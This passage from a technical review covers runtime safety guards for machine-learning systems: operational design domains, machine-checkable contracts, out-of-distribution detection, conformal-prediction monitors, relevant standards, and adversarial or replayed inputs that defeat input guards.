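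A data-derived ODD can grow as new data arrive, which Christensen and colleagues consider an advantage. However, if every new record becomes an anchor, a flight through forbidden conditions makes those conditions part of the domain, so someone has to review each record before adding it. Kaakai and colleagues include such a review, in which engineers analyse outliers from service and decide whether to change the domain.

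### A contract that a machine can check

*MLGuard* (Wong, Barnett and colleagues, 2023) proposes writing the guard's rules in a file from which a program generates the guard. The idea comes from "design by contract", in which each software component declares its preconditions, its postconditions and what happens when a condition fails.

Their sample contract is for a model that detects epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity:

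| Condition | How the guard checks it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs match the distribution of the training data | OOD detector with a confidence threshold of 0.95 | Log a warning |
| Inputs have the right format, including a sampling rate of 256 Hz | Comparison with a declared format | Raise an exception |
| Output probabilities sum to one | Addition | Raise an exception |

The format check can't detect that a recording comes from a child when the model was trained on adults. The distribution check is meant to catch this, but in the sample contract a violation only produces a warning, and the prediction still goes to the doctor. A guard with a fallback would have to withhold the prediction. The output check helps find software faults, but any working softmax passes it, even when the diagnosis is wrong.

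The OOD detector in the sample contract compares likelihoods from two generative models, so the contract relies on those models' assumptions. The contract names the method and the threshold separately from the model, so an engineer could specify a union of balls instead. MLGuard was a proposal without experimental results in 2023, and Wong and colleagues state that it gives no formal guarantee of safety.

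*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) expresses the operating conditions in an ODD as logical axioms. The axioms classify rain, fog and snow as kinds of weather and give every attribute a unit and a constraint. Software can then check the ODD for contradictions and trace which conditions affect a hazardous event. This makes the specification easier to audit, but the guard still needs a sensor or a classifier to detect fog.

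### What OOD detection contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can support one. Hodge et al. consider OOD detection a vital component of a safe autonomous system, useful both for monitoring and for finding gaps in training data. However, they object to treating "in-distribution" as "safe" and "OOD" as "unsafe".

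One example in the literature is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should also work under black ceilings, but a general out-of-distribution (OOD) detector may stop it there because the images are unfamiliar. The robot may be safe in the new building even though its safety case doesn't cover it. An OOD alarm is therefore better evidence that the safety case no longer applies than that an accident is about to happen.

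Hodge and colleagues point out that a system that performs correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. They want the requirements to state measurable error rates, and in safety-critical systems they consider a low rate of false inclusions more important than a high AUROC. But too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

They also found that few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the worst-case time. The simplest distance tests have an advantage because they do the same amount of work for every input. For the vertical collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 anchors and four varying parameters, comparing an input with every anchor takes about 2.5 million coordinate differences. With a million images as anchors, each made of 150,528 numbers, it would take about 150 billion differences per frame.

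### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the third part of a standard on the robustness of neural networks, covers statistical methods. On 8 December 2025 it was a Draft International Standard, still open to comments and changes. Like the second part, it describes a domain by attributes. It requires operators to collect representative data regularly after deployment and test the network against the same thresholds as before, with more frequent tests for riskier uses. It also allows a system to achieve robustness by handing control to a person, in which case the assessment can cover how well the system detects OOD inputs.

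In the draft, OOD conditions include changes in how often familiar inputs occur. Suppose a speech recogniser's intended domain has equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of its users are men. Every recording could pass a membership test, yet overall accuracy could differ from that in the original tests. A guard that examines one recording at a time can't detect this shift, so the regular tests have to detect it.

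EASA issued its first guidance for machine learning in aviation in December 2021, as a concept paper, and later extended it to more autonomous systems. Dario and colleagues report that EASA recognises the need for OOD monitoring and recommends training data that represent an ODD specified beforehand. In April 2026 they still described the safety standards for machine learning as evolving. Kaakai and colleagues had earlier noted that aviation standards contained no process for validating a constituent's ODD and verifying that data cover it.

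### Predicting danger instead of testing inputs

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring whether the system is about to become unsafe, whatever its inputs look like (*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*). They trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these changes, the pole stayed up even though the movements became very unlikely compared with those in training, so an out-of-distribution detector would have raised an alarm needlessly.

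In their test with a simulated model car, safety means staying more than 0.3 metres from every wall for the next five time steps. The monitor works as follows:

1. A network predicts the car's path from its last five states.
2. The monitor finds the smallest predicted distance to a wall and subtracts 0.3 metres. The result, ρ, is positive if the predicted path is safe.
3. It raises an alarm if ρ is below a margin C.
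4. Once the five steps have passed, it calculates the true value of ρ. If the prediction was too high by more than C, this counts as a miss.

The margin comes from adaptive conformal prediction. At each step t, C is the value that a fraction 1 − δₜ of past prediction errors did not exceed, and the monitor updates δₜ by

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues use a target miss rate of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. A miss therefore lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and any other step raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes balance one miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% whatever the distribution of states.

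The price of dropping the distribution is a guarantee that concerns only averages over time. After T steps, the average miss rate is at most

δ + (δ + γ)/(Tγ) = 0.1 + 21/T.

For 200 steps, the maximum length of a run in the car test, the bound is 20.5%. A run could start with 23 misses in a row and still satisfy the bound, and one miss is enough for a collision to happen without warning.

A margin helped in the experiments. In familiar conditions, the car's monitor predicted 40% of violations with no margin and 66% with a margin set by ordinary conformal prediction. Lin and colleagues report that their method, which also retrains the path predictor on its worst mistakes, predicted a larger share of violations than the alternatives in nearly all cases.

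The method also assumes that the monitor has error-free data on the system's state, the map and the position of every obstacle. This is plausible in a simulator. In vision-based landing, however, the network must estimate the aircraft's position from the image, so an unfamiliar image could cause errors in both the model and the monitor. Lin and colleagues' method could complement a guard on the inputs, but replacing the guard would require an independent source of position.

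### Systems that drive themselves out of the domain

A guard may switch to the fallback too late if the model's own actions take the system out of the domain. Suppose a car may use its model only on dry roads and is approaching a wet stretch at 20 metres a second. If its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. A guard that switches only at the first wet frame stops the car 40 metres into the wet stretch, or farther if the brakes work less well there. The domain should therefore contain only states from which the fallback can still succeed. Knuth and colleagues' planner kept a margin for the error in predicting the next state, but the car needs a margin that covers its whole stopping distance.

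Hodge and colleagues describe a design that calculates which states the system could soon reach and switches to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe. Testing such a design requires whole sequences of inputs, because each action affects the next input. ISO/IEC's draft calls this a reachability property and warns that random sampling can miss the sequences that lead to a dangerous state. It recommends statistical tests of this kind only when the network's output has few dimensions.

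The environment can also respond differently to actions while each state still looks familiar. On ice, a car's position and speed may be normal, but braking no longer slows it as expected. A membership test on the current state accepts that state, so the monitor has to compare the state after each action with the one it predicted. Hodge and colleagues describe several detectors that do this.

### Inputs chosen to pass the test

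An attacker can look for an input that the guard accepts and the model gets wrong. Dario and colleagues classify adversarial attacks as errors within the distribution, and ISO/IEC's draft treats resistance to them as robustness inside the domain. On either view, a membership test can be good and still accept such an input, so the model or a later monitor has to handle it.

The hazard formula understates the risk from an attacker because b and m are averages over inputs that nobody chose to defeat the guard. Suppose 1% of inputs come from an attacker who can always find an accepted input on which the model fails. For those inputs b and m are both 1, so they cause 100 failures per 10,000 inputs, compared with 22 in total for the imperfect guard above. A detector that accepts few randomly chosen outside inputs may still be vulnerable to such an attacker.

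A proof about every input in D holds even for inputs in D that an attacker chose. But it covers only the numbers the network receives, which may not match the scene in front of the camera. An attacker who replays a recording of a clear approach supplies images that belong to the domain, and the network may correctly find the runway in them while the aircraft is somewhere else. No membership test on the images alone can detect this. Comparing the position computed from the images with an independent navigation sensor could detect the attack, unless the attacker has also falsified that sensor's readings.
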